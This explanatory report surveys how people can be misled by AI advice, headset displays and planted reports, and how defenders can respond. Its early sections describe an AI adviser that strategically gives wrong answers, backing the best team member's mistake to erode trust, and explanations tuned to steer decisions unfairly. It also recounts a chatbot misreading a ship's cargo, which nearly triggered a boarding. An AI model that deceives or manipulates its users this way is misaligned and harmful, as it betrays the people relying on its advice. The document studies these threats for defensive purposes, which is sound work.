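Before language models wrote explanations, many systems explained a prediction by scoring how much each feature of a case contributed to it. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani found that hand-made explanations of this general type could mislead people into trusting a model, for instance by leaving out a sensitive feature such as race. Li and Yin (2024) automated this kind of manipulation in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

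Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people made decisions after seeing an AI's advice with various explanations. The four tasks were judging whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased, and whether a text was toxic. Li and Yin then trained a small neural network to predict those decisions, and it was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. Finally, they adjusted the explanation scores for each case until the network predicted the decision they wanted. They did not change the AI's recommendation, and the adjusted scores still had to support it.

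In one set of experiments, the explanations were adjusted to make decisions less fair, for example by steering participants towards "high income" for men and "low income" for women. Compared with people who saw standard explanations, participants made significantly more lopsided errors in the income, reoffending and biased-text tasks. The evidence for the toxicity task was only marginal. In another set, the explanations were adjusted to steer participants towards a judgement that combined a person's independent decision with the AI's and was usually more accurate than either. These explanations made participants more accurate in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxicity, where they were already right more than 80% of the time.

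Participants rated the adjusted explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything odd. This is plausible, but the surveys asked for general impressions and didn't ask whether anyone had altered the explanations, so an operator who had been warned might notice more.

To copy the method, an adversary would need a record of how people respond to the system and control over what it displays. Li and Yin therefore urge organisations to secure that record. For a watch team, this means treating the log of which alerts its officers accept or dismiss as sensitive, even though it contains no secret intelligence. A supplier may already have the log and control the display. Since the helpful and harmful versions of the method use the same steps, a buyer should ask whether the scores on the screen describe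 the model's calculation or the supplier has tuned them to change what users do.

### An adviser under hostile control

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied an adversary who controls the AI adviser itself. Twenty-five teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then discussed how many points of influence to place on each person and the AI. The team scored the points it had placed on those who were right, and then saw the correct answer.

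The AI was right 75% of the time in the first ten rounds. In each of the remaining 15, a planning program predicted how the team's trust would change and used the prediction to decide whether the AI should give a wrong answer. When it chose a wrong answer, the AI backed the answer of the team's most accurate member if that person had made a mistake. Thirteen teams faced a version of the attacker that predicted trust with a neural network trained on data from such teams. They scored significantly lower than in the rounds when the AI was honest (p < 0.01). The other 12 faced a version that used a formula from earlier research on trust. Their scores also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.12).

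No team played 25 honest rounds, so tiredness or harder questions could explain part of the drop. The teams became suspicious of the AI and gave its answers fewer points over time, but they did not learn to give their best member more. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the distrust came too late to prevent the harm.

This adversary is much stronger than one who plants a false report, because it knew the correct answers, saw everyone's choices before it committed itself, and learned the result of every round. Few attackers have all of these advantages against a real operations team. But real operators seldom learn within a minute that the advice was wrong, so they may take longer to become suspicious.

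The most useful tactic for a defender to know about is agreeing with the best person's mistake. When an AI has seen the team's answers, its agreement adds little, because a hostile adviser can choose whom to agree with. A team can easily prevent this by having the AI record its answer before anyone enters theirs. Letting another AI weigh everyone's contributions did not solve the problem. Several language models given the records of the games all allocated influence significantly worse in the attacked rounds.

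### Deciding before seeing the advice

The attack worked even though the trivia players wrote down their own answers before they saw the AI's. Designers often recommend this step, a form of cognitive forcing, to reduce overreliance on AI. Cognitive forcing measures interrupt people before they accept a suggestion automatically.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. The physicians first answered unaided. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician gave up the right answer despite having already committed to it. Committing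 first may also have made physicians cling to wrong answers, as they adopted the AI's correct answer in only 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong.

Everyone in that study decided first, so it can't show how they would have done otherwise. Studies that compare the two have mixed results. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in one-off decisions. But three such measures failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing measures may have made the bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans in AI-Assisted* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the measures that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome,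 and busy operators tend to find ways around such steps.

The order in which physicians consult an AI may matter less than designers expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But average gains reveal little about manipulation, because they can hide worse diagnoses in the few cases where the AI is wrong.

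Deciding before reading the AI's advice also leaves a record. If the operator wrote "minelayer" and the AI answered "survey ship", a supervisor can see the disagreement and order a second look. An operator who reads the advice first may never notice a reason to disagree. Writing a short answer takes less than a minute, which an analyst can spare but a pilot who hears a terrain alarm cannot.

A stricter version never shows the operator the AI's advice. Instead, a fixed rule combines the operator's judgement with the AI's, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements in this way raised accuracy. This prevents a persuasive explanation from swaying the operator, but it also means the operator can't use a good one, and an adversary who fools the AI still influences the combined result.

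### Evidence the operator can open

Operators can test an explanation more easily if they can see what it relies on, but a visible source can persuade them even if they don't check it properly. The study by Chanda and colleagues included cases where the AI was wrong and the physician had been right. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 of these cases when they judged that none of the cited passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did.

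These were physicians reading medical text, and the procedure made them judge every passage before they gave their final answer. Chanda and colleagues think the problem came from passages that were on the right topic but didn't establish the answer. For the vessel in the satellite image, an adversary could cite a genuine port record showing that some survey ship visited last year, without having to forge anything.

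The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which passages looked supportive, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Passages that looked supportive were also useful. When physicians had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer in 76.9% of cases if a passage seemed to support it, and in 34.0% if none did. A team that hid the sources to prevent false confidence would probably lose many of those corrections.

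Most people don't look at sources that are a click away. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) measured how often users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on references, and both rates were below 25% for every chatbot. Users were still mostly satisfied with the answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which reviews such findings, notes that people engage more with evidence built into the page, such as in a drop-down panel.

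In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 lay participants claims to assess, each with an AI's verdict and two evidence documents that opened on the same screen. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the documents caused participants to reject wrong verdicts, but it does show that people will read evidence when it is close at hand.

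Participants read less of the evidence when the verdict came with an explanation. Of those who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw a written explanation. Participants with explanations didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts, perhaps because they could still check the evidence when an explanation looked doubtful. An adversary who controls both the explanation and the evidence would remove that safeguard. Some participants also treated statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable, which fits Fan's finding about citations.

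Whether people check an AI's answer depends on how long checking takes. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Designers should therefore show the relevant passage, with a link to the full document for anyone who suspects that the passage is out of context. Chanda and colleagues suggest marking whether a source proves an answer or is only about the same subject. Fan and colleagues propose that software look up every number and citation in an explanation and label each one verified or unverifiable. Neither team has tested its proposal. A "verified" label would be risky if it meant only that the cited document exists, since the adversary may have planted it.

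### A standard format for explanations

If a model can choose its own wording, an adversary who influences it can choose the most persuasive evidence and tone. A fixed format limits these choices. Fan and colleagues recommend step-by-step reasons with explicit limits on certainty, but their study did not test whether this would lower trust in wrong answers.

Changing how an AI's advice is presented can make people follow it more often without making them better at telling when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, some of which broke the advice down in more detail. Between two of the versions, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

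Whether such a change helps depends on how often the advice is right. When 75% of the advice is right, people correctly follow or reject it 67% of the time with the second version, compared with 62% with the first. If the same rates held with less accurate advice, the second version would lose its advantage once fewer than about 47% of the answers were right. An adversary who concentrates on a few cases could push accuracy on those cases far below that without lowering the system's average much. A team that chooses a display by its average accuracy may therefore pick the one that works worst under attack.

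Some formats look better in trials with experts. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats:

| Format of the advice | Gain over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
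|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists followed the ranked list's wrong first choice far more often, even though the list resembles how physicians consider several diagnoses and might seem likely to encourage doubt. A list may make people feel that someone has already weighed the alternatives.

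The evidence is too weak to conclude that step-by-step reasoning is the safest format. The AI was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, while its first choice on the ranked list was right in 65%. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which every format was equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The figures for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per format. The errors were GPT-4's own, so the study didn't test steps that someone had written to persuade.

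Visual explanations don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Warren and colleagues tested explanations of why the AI was uncertain. Participants who saw them accepted 32% of wrong verdicts, while participants who saw no explanation accepted 36%, a difference that could be due to chance.

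A standard format for explanations probably helps more with checking them than with judging them. If every explanation gives its source, the time of the observation and the fact that would prove it wrong, an officer can easily see when one is missing. An adversary can fill in every field, but each entry is then a specific claim that someone can check. The template takes work to write, and a rigid one may leave no room for an unusual detail that would have raised doubt, so it needs a field for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere.

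### A second opinion that argues the other side

Asking another AI for a second opinion can make things worse when it agrees with a wrong answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. Overall, wrong advice misled teams that had started with the right answer in 1.7% of cases, but the rate rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on the wrong answer. When one AI confirmed a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) treats pressure to conform as something designers must weigh against the accuracy gained from more AI advisers.

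Offering people alternatives from the same model has limited value. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Top-2 assistance, which offers such alternatives, made people 17.4 points more accurate on the questions the AI got right. On the questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance. People who saw the AI's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

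A second opinion may be more useful if it challenges the first. Fan and colleagues cite research by Khan and others in which people identified a model's errors by following a debate between two language models, even on tasks beyond their own expertise. Both sides of a debate are fluent, so the reader can't choose between them on fluency and has to compare their evidence. Asking operators to raise objections themselves may also help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans in AI-Assisted* describes earlier work in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken.

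The debate works only if one side can find out what is true. Two models that read the same forged port record may argue about its meaning without either questioning whether the voyages happened. The objecting model should therefore search other sources that, like a good second sensor, the adversary would have to fool by different means. It also shouldn't see the first model's explanation until it has written its own view, for the same reason that the AI in the trivia game should have answered before the students.

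If every answer comes with an objection, the operator has to read two arguments, which may double the time spent on each report. A model told to object will also produce plausible reasons against correct advice. Some operators will then abandon right answers, and others will learn to skip the objections. A team can limit both problems by asking for an objection only before high-stakes or irreversible actions, or when the operator and the AI have recorded different answers. Before adopting even this limited version, the team should test the objecting model on old cases with known outcomes, and count how many wrong answers it helped people catch and how many right answers it led them to abandon.

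## Protecting people who see through mixed-reality headsets

An analyst who doubts a language model's explanation can set it aside and look at the satellite image again. This is harder with a mixed-reality headset, which adds computer-generated objects and labels to the wearer's view of the real world. Soldiers can use these headsets to see around corners or through walls without looking down at a tablet, according to Virginia Tech (2025), which studies them for the US military. But a marker that floats over a building looks like part of the scene, so the wearer may forget that it is a reading and could be wrong.

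The display can also mislead without showing anything false. Clutter can cover a real object, and a delay between the wearer's head movement and the picture's response can make the wearer clumsy or sick. How much of the view the software controls depends on the headset. Microsoft's HoloLens 2 has transparent lenses, so the wearer sees the real scene behind the graphics. Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 show camera video of the surroundings, so software can also change how real objects look.

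### Attacks through the scene and attacks through the software

Researchers don't all mean the same thing by "cognitive attacks", and the term covers both manipulating how users interpret information and compromising the system. Doug Bowman of Virginia Tech describes an adversary who does something in the real world "to make the system misbehave or to confuse the operator". *CAESAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive attacks as deliberate disruptions that overload, mislead or destabilise headset users during a task. In the paper, the adversary works through a compromised application, a malicious server or an outside service that the headset relies on.

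*Modeling Object Attention in Mobile AR for Intrinsic Cognitive Security* (Dirksen, Kumaran et al., 2025) gives an example of an attack that needs no access to the headset. An observer is watching for a small enemy outpost at the edge of a field. The adversary launches a flare elsewhere, sends up a swarm of drones, partly hides the outpost with smoke and sets out dummy equipment that the software marks as targets. The observer could still see the outpost but is attending to something else at the critical moment.

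Attacks through the scene and attacks through the software can look identical to the wearer. An adversary can slow the display by filling the scene with objects for the software to process, and a compromised application can cause the same delay. The wearer can do a quick check by turning towards an empty part of the scene. If the display is still slow, the cause is more likely to be in the headset or its network.

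### DARPA's five categories

In October 2023 the US defence research agency DARPA invited proposals for a programme to protect headset users before soldiers come to depend on the equipment. DARPA's *Intrinsic Cognitive Security (ICS)* (2023) sorts the problems into five categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physiology | The wearer becomes ill | Display lag causes nausea |
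| Perception | The wearer misreads what is there | A virtual object masks a real event |
| Attention | Confusing or irrelevant information distracts the wearer | Unimportant alarms sound at a key moment |
| Confidence | The wearer doubts the headset or the real scene | Inconsistent data lead the wearer to turn the headset off |
| Status | The adversary learns about the wearer | The headset leaks the wearer's location or pupil size |

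An adversary can use a status attack to choose when to try to mislead a user, though the attack itself misleads no one. Brendan David-John of Virginia Tech points out that eye tracking can reveal when a user is distracted or about to select an object.

The programme lasts 36 months, and DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in July 2024. The teams spend the first half mainly on mathematical proofs that a design protects its user, and the second half building prototypes to test whether working headsets can provide that protection. The non-profit research organisation SRI leads one team, which includes Virginia Tech, and the aerospace company Collins Aerospace leads another, according to Iowa State University's *MATRICS*.

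### Proving that a display stays safe

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has some property in every situation the proof covers, whereas a test checks only some of those situations. A proof about a headset may need a model of the wearer as well as the machine. Jeffrey Lubin, who leads the team at SRI, points out that people do not always respond to the same stimulus in the same way, so his team models what a person will probably do.

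In DARPA's example, a model estimates how likely a user is to feel nauseous after a given exposure to display lag, and designers use the model to prove a performance requirement that protects most people. The steps below follow this example with invented figures.

The designers first require that a wearer have at most a 5% chance of nausea during a 30-minute mission, whatever an adversary puts in the scene. They then need a model of the wearer. Suppose experiments suggest that the chance stays at or below 5% as long as lag never exceeds 50 milliseconds.

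Next, they work out what the lag depends on. Suppose the headset takes 20 milliseconds to redraw an empty scene and another half a millisecond for each label:

lag in milliseconds = 20 + 0.5 × number of labels drawn

An adversary who sets out 500 dummy objects could push the lag to 270 milliseconds. The designers therefore limit the software to 60 labels at a time. The lag then cannot exceed 20 + 30 = 50 milliseconds, however many objects are in the scene, and according to the model the chance of nausea cannot exceed 5%.

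The 60-label limit may let 500 dummies crowd a real threat off the display. The designers need a rule for choosing which objects get labels, and another proof that a critical object always keeps its label. That proof works only if the software can recognise a critical object, which the adversary built the dummies to prevent.

### When the model of the wearer is wrong

If the nausea model is wrong, the lag still stays within 50 milliseconds, but the 5% figure may be false. For example, the chance of nausea might actually reach 5% at a lag of 30 milliseconds. Every step of the proof would still pass an automatic check, because the error is in an assumption.

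A model can also be right on average but wrong for particular people. If one wearer in ten had a 41% chance of nausea and the rest had a 1% chance, designers would measure an average of 5%. Even if everyone's chance is exactly 5%, an attack that slows the headsets of a nine-person squad has about a 37% chance of making at least one member sick, assuming their reactions are independent.

People also differ in how easily they are distracted. *AR-TMT* (2025) tested 34 people on a task that required ignoring irrelevant objects in a headset display. Participants' attention-control scores accounted for 20% to 35% of the differences in their performance. A guarantee based on the average user may therefore not hold for the most distractible members of a team, and a status attack could help an adversary identify them.

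DARPA planned for some of this by having a separate contractor compare the human models with new and existing studies, check the proofs with automated tools, and check that the prototypes match the proofs' assumptions. No organisation may both develop and check this work. But a model that matches the studies may still make wrong predictions about soldiers who are tired or under fire.

Some guarantees don't require a model of the mind. For example, designers can prove that pupil measurements never leave the headset unnecessarily by modelling only how data move through its software. A buyer should ask which of a headset's guarantees depend on a model of human behaviour, and who took part in the studies behind that model.

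### Predicting what a wearer will overlook

Dirksen and colleagues tried to build a model of attention that a headset could use to protect its wearer. They pooled four earlier experiments in which people wearing HoloLens 2 searched for gems and then answered questions about whether they had seen other objects, such as a fire hydrant. They used 1,152 answers to model how the object, the scene and the person affected recall. If the model predicted that the wearer would miss something important, the headset could reduce clutter or outline the object.

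The model explained about 25% of the variation in recall and predicted 74.8% of the answers correctly, but these figures overstate its performance. In the first and third experiments, its published scores are the same as those of a rule that predicts people will remember every object. In the fourth, where people forgot 63% of the objects, it mostly predicted that they would forget. It was right on 17 of 18 objects for a participant who remembered one, and on 4 of 18 for a participant who remembered 14. Its most influential input was whether participants knew a memory test was coming. Participants knew this only in the fourth experiment, so the input mainly identified which experiment an answer came from, as Dirksen and colleagues acknowledge.

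A headset that relied on this model would seldom have detected when its wearer needed help. The model was also trained on what people remembered as a proxy for what they noticed, but people can notice an object, act on it and later forget it.

The raw results are more useful to a defender. In one outdoor experiment, only 17% of those asked remembered a billboard or a wagon, both real, while everyone remembered many of the objects that had a virtual version. Having the headset outline important real objects may therefore help, but Dirksen and colleagues have not tested this. The software would also outline any decoy it mistook for something important.

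### Delaying the display

Zhu and colleagues built CAESAR to test attacks on people working together. Their 22 participants, aged 19 to 32, worked in pairs to rescue hostages from a five-floor virtual building while avoiding fire, gas and enemies. The software slowed the display by a different amount on each floor, and every pair met the delays in the same order.

| Floor | Added delay | Rescues timed, all pairs | Average time per rescue |
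|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 11 | 56 seconds |
| 2 | 17 milliseconds | 15 | 62 seconds |
| 3 | 62 milliseconds | 30 | 37 seconds |
| 4 | 9 milliseconds | 21 | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 25 milliseconds | 28 | 35 seconds |

Rescue rates were highest at the two longest delays, 25 and 62 milliseconds. Participants also rated their trust in the system slightly higher at three of the four delays than with no delay. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the slower display by starting rescues earlier.

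Practice is a simpler explanation for much of this. The floor without a delay always came first, when participants had the least experience of the mission, and the last three floors had the most rescues. Zhu and colleagues think familiarity alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the differences between delays were statistically significant. But those tests compared floors, so they cannot separate the effect of a delay from that of its place in the sequence.

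Practice does not explain everything, because the pairs made more rescues on the third floor than on the fourth. The delay may have mattered, or the third floor may have been easier, since the layouts differed. Separating these effects would require different pairs to experience the delays in different orders. Zhu and colleagues intend to do this but say it needs substantially more participants.

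The study is therefore not evidence that delay helps rescuers or that a delay of 62 milliseconds is harmless. Trust may also have risen with practice, which could have hidden a small loss of trust caused by the delays. Supervisors should still have someone measure the delay rather than wait for wearers to complain about a slow display.

CAESAR can also show a false message about a hazard, move the image of a dangerous object away from where the object does harm, record where the wearer is looking, and overload the network or processor. Zhu and colleagues have not yet tested these attacks on people. The false message is the most relevant of these attacks to defending against interpretive manipulation.

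### Noticing that something is wrong

In *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) had people steer a toy car through a miniature city while wearing a Quest 3 headset that showed the hospital's sign as "hotel". Two of the three people in the pilot study did not notice the change and drove to the hospital when asked to drive to the hotel.

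*Is It Real?* (2026) tested four attacks that exploited the difficulty of telling virtual objects from physical ones on 26 people wearing the Vision Pro. The attacks changed the behaviour of 85% to 100% of participants, and some went along with the deception even after spotting it. The attacks that changed behaviour most also gave the best user experience, so a smooth, pleasant experience is not evidence that a display is free from manipulation.

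None of the 26 participants had considered that an adversary might use the headset against them. This fits a 2023 study by Kaiming Cheng and others, which Zhu and colleagues cite, in which users often struggled to attribute odd perceptions to malicious interference. A wearer who sees a label jump will probably blame the headset and restart it, and security staff will never hear about it. Teams can make reporting easier by asking wearers to describe what they saw without deciding what caused it.

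### Software that looks for altered scenes

A headset could also look for manipulation on the wearer's behalf. In *Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to describe the objects in each video frame and judge how much each one matters to the task. They call the resulting network of objects and descriptions a perception graph. Software converts each description into a list of numbers and compares it with descriptions from unaltered frames:

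distance = √(1 − similarity)

Because the AI model words its descriptions differently each time, even unaltered scenes had an average distance of 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.11. In three demonstration attacks on a drone display, the distance was 0.64 for a fake control panel, 0.72 for an altered route and 1.00 for a deleted map, which is 2.9 to 6.2 standard deviations above the average for unaltered scenes.

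Three successes are too few to establish an accuracy rate, and much depends on the alarm threshold. Chen, Hong and colleagues suggest two standard deviations as an example. If normal scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of unaltered frames would also exceed that threshold. A headset that checked one frame a second would raise about 80 false alerts an hour, and its wearer would soon ignore them. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations would remove nearly all of these, but the headset would also miss the fake control panel and the altered route.

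*A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025) introduces CADAR, which extends the method by following each object through a video to detect four kinds of change. CADAR flags altered text or an altered appearance when an object differs too much from its history. It flags a removal when an important object disappears for two frames, and an addition when a new object looks out of place.

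On 160 videos of attacks, each about 5 to 10 seconds long, CADAR was 80.1% accurate, compared with 69.4% for the next best system, Google's Gemini 2.5. CADAR located the altered part of the picture 68% of the time. The accuracy comparison is loose because the researchers scored CADAR frame by frame and the other systems once per video. AI models have improved since, so newer ones would probably raise both figures.

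CADAR needs reference frames that show the unaltered scene, and better models would not remove that need. Its accuracy on altered text rose from about 55% with three reference frames to about 80% with eleven. If an adversary has altered the scene before the wearer looks at it, the reference frames will contain the alteration. The researchers also report no separate false-alarm rate for unaltered video, so a buyer cannot calculate the likelihood ratio of an alert.

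CADAR looks for changes to what the headset displays, so it would probably not flag a real dummy vehicle that has stood in a field all day. To defend against a compromised application, the detector has to run somewhere the application cannot reach, such as the headset's operating system. Zhu and colleagues assume that their adversary cannot reach the operating system.

### Checking outside the headset

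The most direct way to check what a headset shows is to take it off and look at the scene, which takes a few seconds. But the wearer may see very little without it at night or in smoke, and an adversary may want them to remove it at the wrong moment. A colleague without a headset can make the same check while the wearer keeps theirs on.

Comparing views with a colleague's headset is not a reliable way to catch false information. Headsets that work together, like those in CAESAR, synchronise their virtual objects over a network, so a false marker on one can appear on all of them. Headsets that each rely on their own sensors avoid this problem, but a convincing decoy can still fool them all.

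*Is It Real?* recommends attaching provenance to each virtual object so wearers can find out where it came from. It also calls for safeguards at moments of physical interaction. For example, a headset could clear every virtual object from view for a second before the wearer steps onto or reaches for something. Frequent interruptions would irritate wearers and might hide a useful warning, so designers would have to reserve them for actions that could injure someone.

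## Verifying the images and reports that give a reading its context

Someone who takes off a headset no longer sees a false marker on a building, but still remembers what that morning's report said about the place. If an adversary planted a false report, the wearer can see the real building correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Suppose a coastal radar shows a freighter leaving port at two in the morning. A watch officer would normally log it as ordinary trade, but if a report from the day before claims that smugglers loaded missiles onto a freighter there, the same track looks like a reason to launch a patrol boat. Rechecking the radar will only confirm the track, so an officer who has doubts needs to examine the report, which may have been relayed by several people and may not identify its original source.

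One planted report can bias how every team that receives it interprets a reading, but the accurate reports those teams already have also influence their interpretation.

### A news video against accurate reports

In late 2025 NATO ran an experiment that set the two against each other. The only public first-hand account appears to come from Reality Defender, a company that sells software for detecting deepfakes, which are videos, images or recordings fabricated or altered with AI. The company also made the fake material for the experiment.

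In *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, Rauschenbach describes experienced military planners working through a fictional crisis under time pressure. They had trustworthy analytical tools and detailed, verified reports that indicated no imminent threat. Reality Defender added hostile analytical tools and deepfakes, including a news video. Rauschenbach says the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of the video and ordered military action in the fictional region.

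The account doesn't give the number of planners or how many wanted to act. It mentions no control group, such as planners who received everything except the video, so the video's own effect is unknown, and the hostile tools may have contributed. Rauschenbach also blames time pressure, but describes no group that had more time. It is unclear whether the video seemed newer than the reports. If it did, a planner could reasonably have thought the situation had changed.

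NATO does not appear to have published its own results from the experiment. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Advancing Innovation* (2025) describes the programme of rapid experiments that included this one, but presents three other projects. It came out in October, perhaps before the experiment took place. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* repeats the company's account and adds that experienced planners are no better than anyone else at spotting deepfakes. The company's account does not support this claim, because it does not compare the planners with anyone else.

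The experiment therefore shows that some experienced planners can act on a fabricated video even when they have accurate reports, but not how often this happens. Rauschenbach concludes that armed forces need automated deepfake detection. Detection might have helped here, but the planners already had reason to doubt the video, and a detector would not have flagged a genuine video with a false date.

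### Altered satellite images in the Iran war

Satellite images are persuasive context because many people treat them as measurements. Forgers took advantage of this during the US-Israeli war against Iran in 2026. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, describes two of the fakes.

The Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" pictures that supposedly showed the destruction of American radar equipment at a base in Qatar. Researchers found that someone had used AI to alter a 2025 Google Earth image of a different American base, in Bahrain, but by then the picture had received millions of views. A row of cars stood in identical positions in the authentic image and the altered one.

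The other fake supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed a decoy, the painted outline of an aircraft, while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. Tal Hagin, an analyst of information warfare, noticed that the coordinates printed in the image were gibberish. AFP then detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to the images they make. Anyone who believed the image had a reason to discount reports of real damage to Iranian aircraft.

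Some forgers work without AI. Brady Africk, an open-source intelligence researcher, told AFP that some people add signs of damage by hand to ordinary satellite images.

Parked cars and garbled coordinates exposed these forgeries because their makers were careless, and better image generators will make such mistakes less often. Finding the original picture is a more lasting method, though it doesn't show whether the claimed event happened. The Bahrain image proved that the Tehran Times picture was fake, but only a recent image of the Qatari base could show whether Iran had hit a radar there.

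Recent satellite images were becoming harder to get. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, extended its delay on high-resolution images of Iran, the Gulf states and allied bases from four days to two weeks. Vantor, another large supplier, withheld images of American and allied bases. Both companies told the Washington Post that they were not acting on government orders.

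The restrictions may have been justified, since they presumably also made it harder for Iran to assess its own strikes. But for two weeks, even when outsiders could show that a picture of a base was false, they couldn't show what had happened there.

### Effects on the public and on operators

Such fakes do reach the public. The Decoder cites a New York Times investigation that identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, with a combined audience of millions. That figure doesn't show how many viewers believed them, and neither AFP nor The Decoder describes a watch officer or planner who acted on one. Large armed forces can check with their own satellites, but shipping companies, aid agencies and smaller armed forces are more exposed because they often depend on commercial or public images.

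News editors are the closest documented comparison, because checking images is part of their job. Der Spiegel removed several very likely AI-generated pictures from its Iran coverage. The pictures came from the agency SalamPix and reached German image databases through the French agency Abaca Press. The problem also affected Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and the broadcaster WDR. An Iranian photographer admitted to adding images from a platform of Iran's Revolutionary Guards to this supply chain without labelling them. The editors had bought the pictures from a normal supplier, as an operations team might.

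Planted context can also influence governments by making them unsure, though this is hard to prove. An article from the NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2025) describes Russia's response to the 2013 chemical attack at Ghouta, in Syria, as a deliberate campaign to obscure intelligence and stall Western action. The United States did back away from strikes and accept a deal that Russia brokered. But the British parliament had also voted against taking part, and President Obama had chosen to ask Congress first, so it is uncertain how much the campaign contributed.

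### The report about a Chinese ship

The best-documented case of false context reaching operators in 2026 involved no adversary. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that a false intelligence report circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to act on it.

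An analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a chatbot. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* summarises the steps that CNN's sources described to Lillis and Cohen. The analyst asked the chatbot to assess intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and distributed it.

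Four sources told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered the chatbot's part in it. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to its questions.

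The ship was real and so, as far as anyone has reported, was the manifest, but the claim about what the cargo meant was wrong. The second use of AI added no support for that claim, but it removed the signs that it was a chatbot's guess. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as reliable. That probably helped the report get attention, although the claim was alarming enough to do so in any format.

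Officials might have caught the error sooner with a routine for checking AI output. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, some intelligence officials said the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster.

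### The exercise tape of 1979

A simulation had set off a similar alarm 47 years earlier. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack, as did screens at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile force and at the Pentagon's command centre. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

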